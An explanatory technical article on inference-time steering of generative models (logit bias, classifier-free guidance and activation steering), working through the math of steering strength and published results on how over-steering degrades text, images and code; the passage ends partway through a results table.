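# How strongly to steer an AI model at inference time, and what steering too hard costs

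## Three ways to push a model while it generates

Inference-time steering techniques change what a generative AI model produces while it runs, without altering its trained parameters. ("Inference" means running a model, as opposed to training it.) The person steering chooses what to encourage, such as a single word, a closer fit to the prompt or a broad trait like caution, and sets a number for how hard to push towards it. That number is the steering strength, which is called a logit bias, a guidance weight or a steering coefficient, depending on the method. Definitions of steering vary. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) and *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) use the word only for changes to a model's internal activations, whereas *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) also counts prompting. Changes to a model's scores and predictions belong in the same family as changes to its activations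 because they use the same simple arithmetic.

### From scores to words and pictures

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in that vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that token i with logit z(i) gets the probability

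p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the text "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A push that changes one word can therefore change everything after it.

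Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 2 to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 2 only to the logit for "that" raises the word's probability from 0.08 to 0.39 and reduces the other three probabilities proportionally.

Steering moves the output in a direction that somebody has chosen, whereas lowering the temperature strengthens whatever the model already ranked highest. Temperature, the more familiar setting, divides every logit by the same number before softmax. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

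To compute the logits, the network passes a vector, a long list of numbers, through a stack of layers for each token position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) is the paper researchers usually cite for this description. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into logits. The values the network computes along the way are its activations. Because the residual stream is a sum, anyone with access to it can add another term, which becomes part of the input to every later layer.

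Developers train a diffusion image generator by adding random noise to real images and having the network estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image, taking the text prompt into account, and the program removes part of it. After many steps, a picture remains. Most diffusion image generators don't sample tokens or produce logits, so steering acts on the noise estimate at each step.

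### Strength times direction

Each of the three controls takes something the model has computed and adds a direction multiplied by a strength:

new value = starting value + strength × direction

| Control | Starting value | Direction | Strength | Ordinary generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit bias | The logits | 1 for each chosen token, 0 for the rest | The bias | 0 |
| Guidance | The prediction without the prompt | Prediction with the prompt minus prediction without it | γ | 1 |
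| Activation steering | Activations at a chosen layer | A steering vector, v | α | 0 |

A logit bias changes the final scores, as in the example of "that" above. The user has to name the tokens, so the method works precisely on specific words but is clumsy for anything without fixed wording, such as politeness.

Guidance runs the model once with the prompt and once without it, then uses the difference between the two predictions to measure the prompt's effect. A guidance weight above 1 exaggerates that effect. The technique comes from image generation, and *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to text. Developers have to train image models for it by leaving out the prompt some of the time, but language models need no special training because they can already continue a text with its opening removed. The second run almost doubles the computation.

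Activation steering changes the activations inside the network. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) illustrates it with a vector for "code safety". The researcher runs safe and malicious prompts through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the malicious average from the safe average to get v. On a new prompt, the program replaces the stream vector h at that layer with h + αv. The method relies on a widely held hypothesis that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space, so that moving further in a direction strengthens the concept.

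The coefficient α has no natural unit, so values from different papers can be compared only if the length of each vector is known. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) rescales the direction to length 1, so a coefficient of 5 means a move of length 5. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use the raw difference of averages, so the same coefficient means a move of five times that difference.

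Activation steering and logit bias become the same operation at the end of the network. If the final matrix W turns the stream vector h into logits Wh, then adding αv gives W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv, which is a bias of αWv across the entire vocabulary. The simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze has exactly this structure. Most real models rescale the stream just before this step, so the match is only approximate for them. A vector added halfway up a real network passes through many nonlinear layers first, and no fixed list of token biases would reproduce its effect on every prompt. This lets activation steering change tone and attitude, but it also makes the effects of a given α harder to predict.

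### Who can use which control

Score biasing is the simplest of the three controls, but not every hosted model supports it. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference describes a parameter, logit_bias, that takes a value from −100 to 100 for each token and adds it to the token's logit before sampling. Values between −1 and 1 should make a token more or less likely, while values near −100 should ban it and values near 100 should force it. The same reference warns that support for parameters differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts listed logit_bias among the parameters that reasoning models did not support. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists the field as ignored, so setting it has no effect and normally produces no error.

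Guidance on text needs the complete set of scores from two runs at every token, so in practice it is a tool for whoever operates the model. Image-generation programs, however, commonly let users set the guidance weight. Activation steering works inside the network, so it requires the model's weights, which the developer has and anyone can get if the model is openly released. It adds very little computation. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* describes steering Llama and Qwen models of up to 70 billion parameters with no additional passes through the network.

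### Why steer at all

The main alternative to steering is further training. Fine-tuning on examples of the wanted behaviour requires data and computing time, and it produces a new set of weights to store and test. To make a difference-of-averages vector, the operator runs the model on two sets of prompts and subtracts the average activations for one set from those for the other. Turning the vector off restores the original model exactly, and the operator can choose a different strength for each request.

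However, the two approaches are more similar than they look. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that a layer computes Wh + b, where h is the layer's input, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants called the bias. Adding a multiple of the steering vector v to the output is the same as changing b while the model runs. Fine-tuning changes W, or both W and b, and an operator can also scale those changes at run time. In this framework, the methods differ mostly in how many numbers they change. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, a steering vector has 4,000 numbers, while a full update has about 16 million.

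Prompting is the stronger rival because it needs no special access and often works better. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) note that simple prompts often beat existing activation methods on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards given concepts. They present their own method, which learns a path through activation space instead of a single fixed shift, as the first learned method to consistently outperform prompting on that benchmark. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that prompts do better because they act strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others. A constant vector pushes equally hard on every token, whether it is a comma or a word that carries the trait, and the popular steering methods do not reproduce the pattern seen with prompts.

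Prompts don't give users precise control over how strongly a model follows an instruction. A user can write "enthusiastic" or "very enthusiastic" but has no way to ask for 20% more, and a weaker model may ignore the instruction altogether. Sanchez and colleagues told GPT4All, a small open chat model, to respond enthusiastically, then asked it about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Ordinary sampling produced a flat encyclopaedic summary. With the same instruction and a guidance weight of 5, the answer opened "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" and went on to explain the affair.

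### Why not push harder

Suppliers advise against raising the strength until the model complies, even if more strength brings more adherence, meaning that the output shows more of what the operator asked for. In a help page on logit bias, which can be set as high as 100, OpenAI gives the example of adding 5 to the token "microwave" in a sentence about reheating soup, and recommends a smaller value if the word comes up too often.

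Xu and colleagues distinguish between whether an output has the quality it was steered towards and whether it still does the task. Asked for a short restaurant review, a model steered towards praise may write that the food was excellent, which is both positive and a review. Pushed too far, it may produce something like "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##", which still contains a positive word but is no longer a review. A check for praise alone might pass both. The damage can also be much harder to notice. When Sanchez and colleagues raised the guidance weight on arithmetic word problems, large values still gave answers in the proper format, but more of them were wrong.

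Over-steering means pushing a model past the point where more strength does more harm than good. No single strength is likely to suit every input, since *When is Your LLM Steerable?* reports that using one fixed coefficient across varied inputs often gives poor results. Finding that point requires measuring what steering damages as well as what it achieves.

For text, the most common automatic measure is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a passage. It is e raised to the average of −ln p over the passage's tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model predicted each token as well as a random guess among 20 equally likely tokens. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how spread out a probability distribution is before sampling. The four-word example above has an entropy of 1.75 bits out of a possible 2, and a temperature of 0.5 reduces it to 1.34.

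Neither number measures whether a passage makes sense as an answer. To measure that, researchers have a second language model, called a judge model, score the output for coherence using written instructions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) scores both coherence and the target trait for every method it compares. According to its review, earlier work had not scored the two together.

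Image researchers rely on statistics over whole sets of pictures. To compute the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), they run generated and real images through a standard image-recognition network and measure the distance between the two sets of internal features, based on their averages and spreads. A lower FID is better. The Inception Score uses the same network's labels but needs no real images. It is high when the network labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across the set. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space that real images occupy, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region that generated images occupy. A generator that repeatedly produces one realistic picture therefore has high precision and almost no recall.

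The usual metric for computer code is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes a set of tests. Pass@1 measures accuracy, while pass@100 also rewards diversity, because a hundred copies of the same wrong program score no better than one.

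## Adding a bias to token scores

A logit bias changes one term in the softmax formula. If a token has probability p and the operator adds b to its logit, the token's term grows by a factor of e^b while every other term stays the same. The new probability is

p′ = p·e^b / (1 − p + p·e^b).

The rule is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

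p′ / (1 − p′) = e^b · p / (1 − p).

Adding a bias b to a token's score multiplies the token's odds by e^b. A bias of 1 multiplies them by 2.7, a bias of 5 by 148 and a bias of 10 by about 22,000. A negative bias of the same size divides them by the same factor.

### How an available word becomes a repeated one

If a model would choose a word with probability 0.1%, a bias of 2 raises that to about 0.7%, a bias of 5 to 13% and a bias of 10 to 96%. While the word is still rare, each extra unit of bias nearly triples its probability. The probability then rises from 10% to 90% over just 4.4 units, between biases of 4.7 and 9.1. A rarer word needs a larger bias to reach 10%, but the same 4.4 units take it from there to 90%.

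The program applies the bias at every step, but the effect depends heavily on context. If context made no difference, a bias of 5 would produce about 13 uses of the word in every 100 tokens, roughly twice the frequency of "the" in ordinary English. Where a sentence calls for an appliance, the model might give "microwave" a probability of 10%, which a bias of 5 raises to 94%. Where the word makes no sense, its probability might be one in a million, which a bias of 5 raises to only 0.015% and a bias of 10 raises to 2%. As the bias increases, the word first takes over the places where it fits, then spreads to places where it doesn't. The bias also stays the same no matter how many times "microwave" has already appeared.

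An earlier version of OpenAI's help page reported that, in its recipe example, "microwave" often failed to appear with a bias of 1 and appeared too often with a bias of 10. OpenAI settled on 5.

A single word may need more than one bias. OpenAI's current page shows how to ban "time" by setting −100 for two tokens, one with a leading space and one without. Even then, the model can write the word with a capital letter or assemble it from smaller pieces. If a word has no token of its own, the user has to bias its pieces, which changes the odds of every other word that contains them.

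### What the commercial setting accepts

OpenAI allows biases from −100 to 100, a far wider range than most uses require. A bias of 100 multiplies a token's odds by about 3 × 10^43, and nearly all the gradual control is between −10 and 10.

It is harder to tell which current models accept the setting. The help page limits it to "supported Chat Completions models" but doesn't list them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature, top_p and log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering, but its list of settings to remove doesn't include logit_bias. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning off. The exclusion Microsoft listed covered older models such as o3 and o4-mini. Developers can test a model by banning a word it would almost certainly use and checking the output. A successful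 request is weak evidence that the setting works, since an interface may ignore the field.

### Tilting a whole distribution

Tilting extends the same operation from one token to anything a number can rate. Let p(x) be the original probability of an output x, and let r(x) be the amount of the wanted quality in it. Tilting with strength λ gives

p_λ(x) = p(x)·exp(λr(x)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ p(x)·exp(λr(x)).

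A logit bias is the case in which r is 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the rest, with λ = b.

Write E_λ[r] for the average of r after tilting. Differentiating ln Z(λ) once gives this average, and differentiating it again gives the variance of r:

dE_λ[r]/dλ = E_λ[r²] − (E_λ[r])² = Var_λ(r).

The wanted quality thus grows at a rate equal to its variance. A small push gains a lot when the likely outputs differ widely in r, but a push gains nothing when they all have the same r.

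The usual measure of how far the distribution has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(q‖p) is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over outputs drawn from q, in units called nats. For a tilted distribution,

KL(p_λ‖p) = λE_λ[r] − ln Z(λ).

The derivative of this expression is λ·Var_λ(r), which is zero at λ = 0. For small λ, the divergence is therefore about λ²·Var(r)/2, while the gain in r is about λ·Var(r). Doubling a small λ doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence. Divergence also grows quadratically for small activation pushes. Dividing the derivative of the divergence by that of the gain shows that, at any strength, divergence grows at a rate of λ nats per further unit of r.

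The small-push formula assumes that the variance stays roughly constant, which is true only for small pushes. The table applies the exact formulas to the word from the earlier example and to a token that starts at 50%.

| Bias | Rare word: probability | Rare word: KL (nats) | Common token: probability | Common token: KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 | 73% | 0.11 |
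| 2 | 0.73% | 0.008 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.51 | 99.3% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 6.43 | 99.995% | 0.69 |

The rare word's variance grows as the bias makes the word more likely, so the KL divergence from the unbiased distribution soon exceeds the quadratic estimate. At a bias of 2, it is four times the estimate. For the common token, the divergence levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the model would have chosen that token half the time anyway and the bias can't raise its probability above 1.

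No other method reaches a given average of r with less divergence. To see why, take any distribution q with the same average of r as p_λ. Since ln(p_λ(x)/p(x)) equals λr(x) − ln Z(λ), its average is the same under q as under p_λ, and so

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_λ) + KL(p_λ‖p).

A KL divergence is never negative, so q costs at least as much as p_λ, and the costs are equal only if the two distributions are identical.

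### Why the best step does not give the best text

This guarantee covers the distribution that the operator tilts. A logit bias tilts the distribution for one token at a time, but the operator usually wants the whole text to have some property.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the chosen word has probability 0.001 at each position, and the operator wants the word to appear at least once. About 9.5% of unsteered texts already contain it, so the operator could generate drafts until one does, which would take between ten and eleven drafts on average. This is the limit of tilting whole texts more and more strongly towards "contains the word", and the resulting distribution has a KL divergence from the unsteered one of −ln 0.095, or about 2.4 nats. A bias of 5 on the word at every position also makes it almost certain to appear, but the divergence is 0.51 nats at each of 100 positions, or 51 nats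 in total, and the text contains the word about 13 times on average.

Multiplying the steps together shows where the two procedures part. Under a constant bias, a text x that contains the word n(x) times has probability

p(x)·exp(b·n(x)) / (Z₁·Z₂·…·Z_T), where Z_t = 1 − p_t + p_t·e^b

and p_t is the word's original probability at position t. Tilting the whole text towards a higher count would divide by a single constant. The stepwise version divides by a product that is large for texts in which the word had many natural openings, so it undervalues the sentences that prepare a place for the word.

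The correct rule would multiply each candidate token's probability by the average of exp(λr) over all the texts the model might write after it. If r records only whether the word appears, this factor is the same for every candidate once the word has appeared, so it no longer changes their probabilities. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, describe a similar target distribution over whole texts and point out that nobody can sample from it directly, because computing Z would require summing over every possible sequence.

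Their own method lets later parts of a draft influence the biases on earlier ones. A GPT-2 model writes a complete draft, and a separate scoring function, such as a sentiment classifier, rates it. The program uses the gradient of that rating to propose a better token for each position. The model then writes the text again, and at each position the program penalizes every token in the vocabulary according to its distance in meaning from the proposed one. The program rescales this bias to the same overall size as the logits and multiplies it by a weight that decreases steadily from the start of the text to the end. After 20 rounds for sentiment, or 200 for keywords, the program keeps the draft that the scoring function rated best.

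On positive sentiment, an outside classifier gave these texts an average score of 0.975, against 0.878 for the earlier biasing method BOLT. Perplexity was slightly worse, at 11.8 against 9.9. Another competitor, LM-Steer, which learns a transformation of the model's word embeddings, scored 0.948 but had a perplexity of 72. In one of its continuations, a horseman delivers something "stunningly beautiful, wonderfully lyrical, beautifully tender." When a keyword was required, the new method included it 99% of the time at a perplexity of 23, while two older methods included it every time but at perplexities of 242 and 475. Selecting the best of many drafts probably accounts for some of these results, and the sentiment texts were at most 50 tokens long. The trade-off also remains, since control improved and fluency fell when Pynadath and Zhang raised the bias weight.

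The strongest possible bias is a hard rule, which gives zero probability to any text that breaks it. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) required sentences about 20 occupations to include one word from a list of ten such as "confident" and "decisive", and one from a second list of ten such as "caring" and "loyal", which allowed 100 pairs. GPT-2 Large with a decoder that enforced the rule complied in all 10,000 sentences but used only 13 of the pairs. A Llama model fine-tuned on 750 balanced examples complied 99.87% of the time and used all 100.

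The rule caused only part of the loss of variety. The decoder also used beam search, which looks for the most probable sentences, so it repeatedly produced phrases like "confident and caring". Sampling drafts at random and keeping those that followed the rule would have preserved the model's own mix of pairs. The repetitive sentences had a perplexity of 30, compared with 68 for the fine-tuned model's sentences, because clichés are easy to predict.

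### A style bias that collapses

A researcher can bias thousands of tokens at once by deriving the biases from a collection of texts. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, built tables of how often each token occurs in a corpus, overall and after the previous one or two tokens. At each step, the program added λ times a weighted sum of the logarithms of those frequencies to the logits of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Ahmed tested 14 values of λ between 0 and 1 on 20 prompts. The three corpora were *Don Quixote* in English, news headlines and scientific abstracts. The model generated 256 tokens in each run, always choosing the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding).

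With *Don Quixote*, average perplexity under the original model fell from 43.4 at λ = 0 to 21.1 at λ = 0.1. The output also moved closer to the book's style, as measured by a 25% drop in perplexity under the style tables. Larger values of λ undid both gains, and at λ = 0.8 the original model's perplexity exceeded 1,500. No value worked well for the other corpora. With the headlines, many small values gave perplexities of 900 to 1,700, and with the abstracts, every value from 0.15 upwards gave more than 6,000. Simply prompting the model to write like Cervantes reduced perplexity to 7.6 and improved the match with the book by 77%.

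Ahmed attributes the collapse to the tables, which favor words that fit the last two tokens and ignore the rest of the text, and attributes the failure on headlines and abstracts to their many authors. The printed formula suggests a further cause, which the paper doesn't discuss. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every token listed in the tables loses score, while unlisted tokens keep theirs. A token that follows the current pair half the time in *Don Quixote* loses 0.42 at λ = 1 from the three-token table alone, while one that the book never uses there loses nothing. The results fit this explanation, since the share of output tokens found among the 5,000 most common in the headlines had dropped from 83% to 45% at λ = 0.9, when a push towards the corpus should have raised it. If the program followed the printed formula, the sweep shows how suddenly a bias in the wrong direction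 can ruin a small model's text, but is little evidence of whether a correctly directed one would work.

Even at λ = 1, the original and altered token distributions diverged by an average of only about 0.06 bits per step, out of a maximum of 1. Greedy decoding magnifies such small changes whenever they swap the top two candidates. Some failures did not raise perplexity. At λ = 0.4, one story kept returning to the rain on the narrator's skin and the salt on her lips, yet its perplexity was 1.4, better than the unsteered version's 1.9.

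### A style bias that fails gently

An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, also take their scores from labeled texts, but their method, SWAI, biases only tokens that the model already ranks highly. They score each token by how much more often it occurs in texts of the wanted kind than in the others, and discount scores based on few occurrences. At every step, SWAI takes the model's 100 highest-ranked tokens and adds the same bias, δ, to the 50 with the best scores.

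In the sweep, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level, and GPT-4o judged which level each result had reached. The judge's label matched the target for 64.7% of texts at δ = 1.0 and 84.5% at δ = 1.5. Accuracy then declined gradually at δ = 2.0 and 2.5. An and colleagues explain that a large bias starts to override the model's preferences among the 100 candidates, so the writing becomes less coherent and its reading level harder to recognize.

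The odds rule explains why the decline is gentle. All the favored tokens gain the same amount, so their probabilities relative to each other don't change, and only the group's total share shifts. If the group starts with half the probability, it reaches 82% at δ = 1.5 and 92% at δ = 2.5. Even an infinite bias would only confine the model to 50 tokens that it already ranked highly. The KL divergence from the unbiased distribution would be 0.69 nats in this case, the same as for the common token in the table. The divergence is larger where the only sensible next word falls outside the group, such as in the middle of a name or a fixed phrase. The experiment stopped at δ = 2.5, so it doesn't show how a much stronger bias would affect the text.

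An and colleagues also checked that the scores, rather than the disturbance itself, caused the result. Shuffling the scores among the tokens reduced accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 points. When they used another level's scores to target elementary text, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. Three human readers identified the intended level in 63% to 78% of cases, depending on the level. This was less often than GPT-4o did, but well above the one in three expected from guessing.

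The same δ had different side effects on different tasks. On reading level, SWAI's perplexity was 8.9, compared with 12.0 for prompting. When the task was to make requests polite, neutral or rude, SWAI was again more accurate than prompting, but its perplexity was 25.9, compared with 18.6 for prompting. Prompting was a weak baseline here because the Llama models had not been trained to follow instructions.

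### Biasing a text that fills in all at once

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, taking the ones they are most confident about first. *DLM-SWAI* (An and Han, 2026) adapts the method to two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. It drops the restriction to 100 candidates. It limits each token's score to between −8 and 8, multiplies it by λ, and adds the result to the logits at every blank in each of 128 steps.

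The bias affects the order in which the model writes words as well as which words it chooses. It raises the model's confidence in favored tokens, so the program fixes them early, and the model then has to fit the remaining words around them. A small preference can build up this way over many steps.

An and Han found that accuracy on the politeness task kept rising with λ, even after the text became incoherent. At λ = 2.0, steering a question about a game's release date towards politeness produced "for you please for for you for you" and more of the same. At this setting, the highest-scoring tokens receive a bias of 2 × 8 = 16, which by the odds rule multiplies their odds by almost nine million. "For", "please" and "you" are among the five most polite tokens in the earlier SWAI table for the same collection of requests, with scores above 8. The judge model was instructed to rate politeness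 separately from fluency where possible, so nonsense made of polite words could still be rated polite.

An and Han therefore ignored the accuracy curve and chose the largest λ at which each model still wrote coherent text, which was 0.7 for LLaDA and 0.5 for Dream. These settings limit the bias to 5.6 for LLaDA and 4 for Dream. With them, perplexity was lower than under prompting or activation steering in five of six comparisons.

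The same strength affected some targets much more than others. Human readers recognized 92% of the texts meant to be elementary but only 57% of those meant to be intermediate. In the score tables, 206 tokens clearly marked elementary writing and only four marked intermediate writing. This is an example of the variance rule, since a bias has very little to amplify when almost every token has a score near zero.

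## Guidance weights in text generation

An operator who sets a logit bias has to choose which tokens to bias and by how much. With guidance, the operator chooses only the overall strength, because the program calculates a separate bias for every token by comparing the model's predictions with and without the prompt.

### The rule, one token at a time

Before each new token, the program runs the model twice. One run gets the prompt, c, followed by the text written so far, and the other gets only the text written so far. Every candidate token w then has two probabilities, p(w|c) with the prompt and p(w) without it. The program gives each token the score

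log p(w) + γ(log p(w|c) − log p(w)),

converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, and draws a token. It appends that token to both inputs and starts again. At the very beginning the second run has no text to continue, so in their benchmark tests Sanchez and colleagues started it with the last token of the prompt.

A weight of 0 ignores the prompt, and a weight of 1 is ordinary generation. Rewriting the rule in probabilities shows what a higher weight does:

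new probability ∝ p(w|c) × (p(w|c) / p(w))^(γ − 1),

where ∝ means that the program rescales the results to sum to 1. This is tilting with strength γ − 1 towards the logarithm of the ratio in brackets. By Bayes' rule, that ratio equals p(c|w) / p(c), the factor by which seeing the token would raise the probability of the prompt. Guidance therefore favors words that give the prompt away, and these aren't always the words that answer it best.

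Guidance tends to weaken as the answer gets longer. Once a story about sailing has mentioned a harbor and a mast, the run without the prompt also predicts sailing words, so the ratios between the two runs' probabilities move towards 1. A logit bias on the same words would stay constant.

### Choosing what to push away from

The second run can also have its own prompt, called a negative prompt, which describes what the output should move away from. Sanchez and colleagues gave a chat model an instruction that ended by asking for "a sad response", and used the model's default instruction, which asked for "an appropriate response", as the negative prompt. The two instructions were otherwise the same, so guidance mainly exaggerated the sadness.

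Context-aware decoding uses the same arithmetic to make a model rely more on a document, which is included in one run and left out of the other. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) tests this method at a setting equivalent to γ = 1.9.

In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) give examples of why a prompt might need such help. They told Llama 2 7B Chat that the official language of France is English, then asked for the official language of a Frenchman's country. The added text raised the logit for "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered the logit for "French" from 19.3 to 17.6, so "French" was still 0.5 higher. If the guidance rule is applied to these logits, a weight of 1.08 would be enough to reverse the order. Even questions of the same form can need very different weights. A similar question about Spain and Arabic would need a weight of 2.8, because the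 added text raised the logit for "Arabic" by only 0.7 and barely changed the one for "Spanish".

Guidance runs the model twice, and an operator could use the extra compute to run a larger model instead. Sanchez and colleagues compared guided models with unguided ones twice their size on nine tasks. Five tasks showed no significant difference, two favored guidance, and two favored the larger model. Guidance needs less memory than the larger model because both runs use the same weights. Even so, *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that language-model operators have not widely adopted it.

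### How a rare word can win

Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a sailing holiday, and the text so far ends with "They hurried back to the". For simplicity, assume the model considers only four words, each a single token. The table gives their probabilities without the prompt and at four guidance weights.

| Next word | Without the prompt | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
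| boat | 30% | 60% | 72.6% | 77.5% | 19.1% |
| house | 60% | 30% | 18.1% | 9.7% | 0.6% |
| hotel | 9.999% | 9.9% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| brigantine | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 6.5% | 79.5% |

A little guidance does what the operator wants, making "boat" more likely and "house" less likely. But the prompt only doubles the probability of "boat", while it multiplies the probability of "brigantine" by 100, so each extra unit of γ multiplies the odds of "brigantine" against "boat" by 50. The probability of "boat" peaks at about 78% near γ = 1.9, and "brigantine" overtakes it at about γ = 2.6, although the prompted model would have chosen "brigantine" only once in a thousand times.

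"Hotel" loses almost all its probability for a different reason. It suits the story about as well as it suits any other text, so its ratio is close to 1 and it gains nothing while other words become more likely. Strong guidance suppresses ordinary words that fit the prompt but aren't distinctive of it.

At high weights, the outcome also depends on very small probabilities, which training does little to make accurate. If the run without the prompt gave "brigantine" 0.01% instead of 0.001%, with the difference taken from "hotel", the probability of "brigantine" at γ = 3 would be 3.7% instead of 79.5%. An error of less than a hundredth of a percentage point in one run can therefore change which word the model writes.

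### Removing implausible words

The usual fix is to exclude any token to which the prompted model assigns a low probability. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this when they tested ways to make chat models obey system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. They kept only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the most likely token, then applied guidance to those.

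In the sailing example, the cut-off is 6%, a tenth of the 60% for "boat". It removes "brigantine" at every weight, including γ = 1. This prevents the absurd result but not the loss of variety, since "boat" gets 93% at γ = 3. Among the tokens that remain, one that is less likely at γ = 1 can still become the most likely at a higher weight. At γ = 3, a token with a tenth of the top token's original probability overtakes it if its ratio is more than 3.2 times as large.

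Mu and colleagues report only modest gains from the cut-off. Their main results stop at γ = 2, where "brigantine" would still have a probability of only 6.5%, so they give little evidence of how much the cut-off helps at higher weights, where it matters most.

Guidance helped Llama 3.1 8B Instruct considerably. In one test, the conversation contained demonstrations of unrelated tasks, such as translation, that could distract the model from its system prompt. The model passed 63.3% of these cases without guidance and 78.8% at γ = 1.6. On instructions that a program can check, such as length limits, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 77.2% at γ = 1.9. Scores on a set of rule-following games hardly changed.

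The benefit of guidance largely disappeared after Mu and colleagues trained the model further on realistic system prompts and on pairs of better and worse answers. The retrained model passed 81.3% of the distraction cases without guidance and between 80.8% and 83.9% with it. Training alone raised the pass rate more than guidance did on the original model.

### The first tests on text

Sanchez and colleagues first compared a mild guidance weight, γ = 1.5, with ordinary generation on standard benchmarks. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. But all four sizes of LLaMA did worse on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall; BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage; and WinoGrande, which tests the meaning of ambiguous pronouns. On TriviaQA, LLaMA-7B fell from 56.0% to 52.7%.

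Their experiment on code shows how guidance affects variety. HumanEval consists of 164 Python tasks, each with a description and tests that the finished program must pass. The table gives results for CodeGen-350M, a small code model, at a temperature of 0.2.

| γ | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 17.3% | 18.9% |
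| 1.5 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| 1.75 | 10.3% | 16.0% | 18.2% |
| 2.0 | 8.6% | 14.6% | 17.6% |

At γ = 1.1, a single attempt succeeds slightly more often, but a hundred attempts together solve fewer tasks. The model's outputs become less varied before they become less accurate. The first drop in pass@100 is only about three tasks, but pass@100 falls further at every higher weight. Sanchez and colleagues found many tasks that the unguided model solved occasionally and the guided model never solved. An operator who samples many programs and keeps the one that passes the tests would do better without guidance here. The paper also tested two larger models but prints identical figures for both, so those results are unreliable.

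WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B answered arithmetic word problems from a set called GSM8K, writing out their reasoning first. A low guidance weight produced more answers in a valid format and more correct ones, while strong guidance gave well-formed but wrong answers.

Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance with human judges, pairing 25 system prompts with 46 user questions in 1,740 random combinations. GPT4All-J answered each combination twice, once without guidance and once at a random weight γ from 1 to 6. In 611 blind votes, 71 people chose which answer better followed the system prompt and which was more relevant to the question. Guidance did best at γ = 3, where 75% preferred the guided answer for following the system prompt. The guided answer got 52% on relevance, about chance, but did worse from γ = 4 upwards. If the votes were spread evenly, each weight had only about 100, which gives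 the 75% a margin of error of roughly 8 points. The enthusiastic answer about Cambridge Analytica used γ = 5, a weight at which relevance suffered.

Guidance also narrowed the choice of next token. Across 32,902 examples, it lowered the average entropy of Falcon-7B's predictions from 5.4 to 4.7. It also changed how the tokens ranked, whereas lowering the temperature reduces entropy without changing their order. Only about half of the tokens that made up the top 90% of probability were the same with and without guidance.

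### Newer chat models

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, tested guidance on five more recent open models, using either a default assistant prompt or a purpose-written negative prompt in the second run. Their strength α equals γ − 1. The table shows two of their measures: strict accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and the share of in-domain questions that a specialist assistant agreed to answer.

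| Model | IFEval, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | In-domain answers, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
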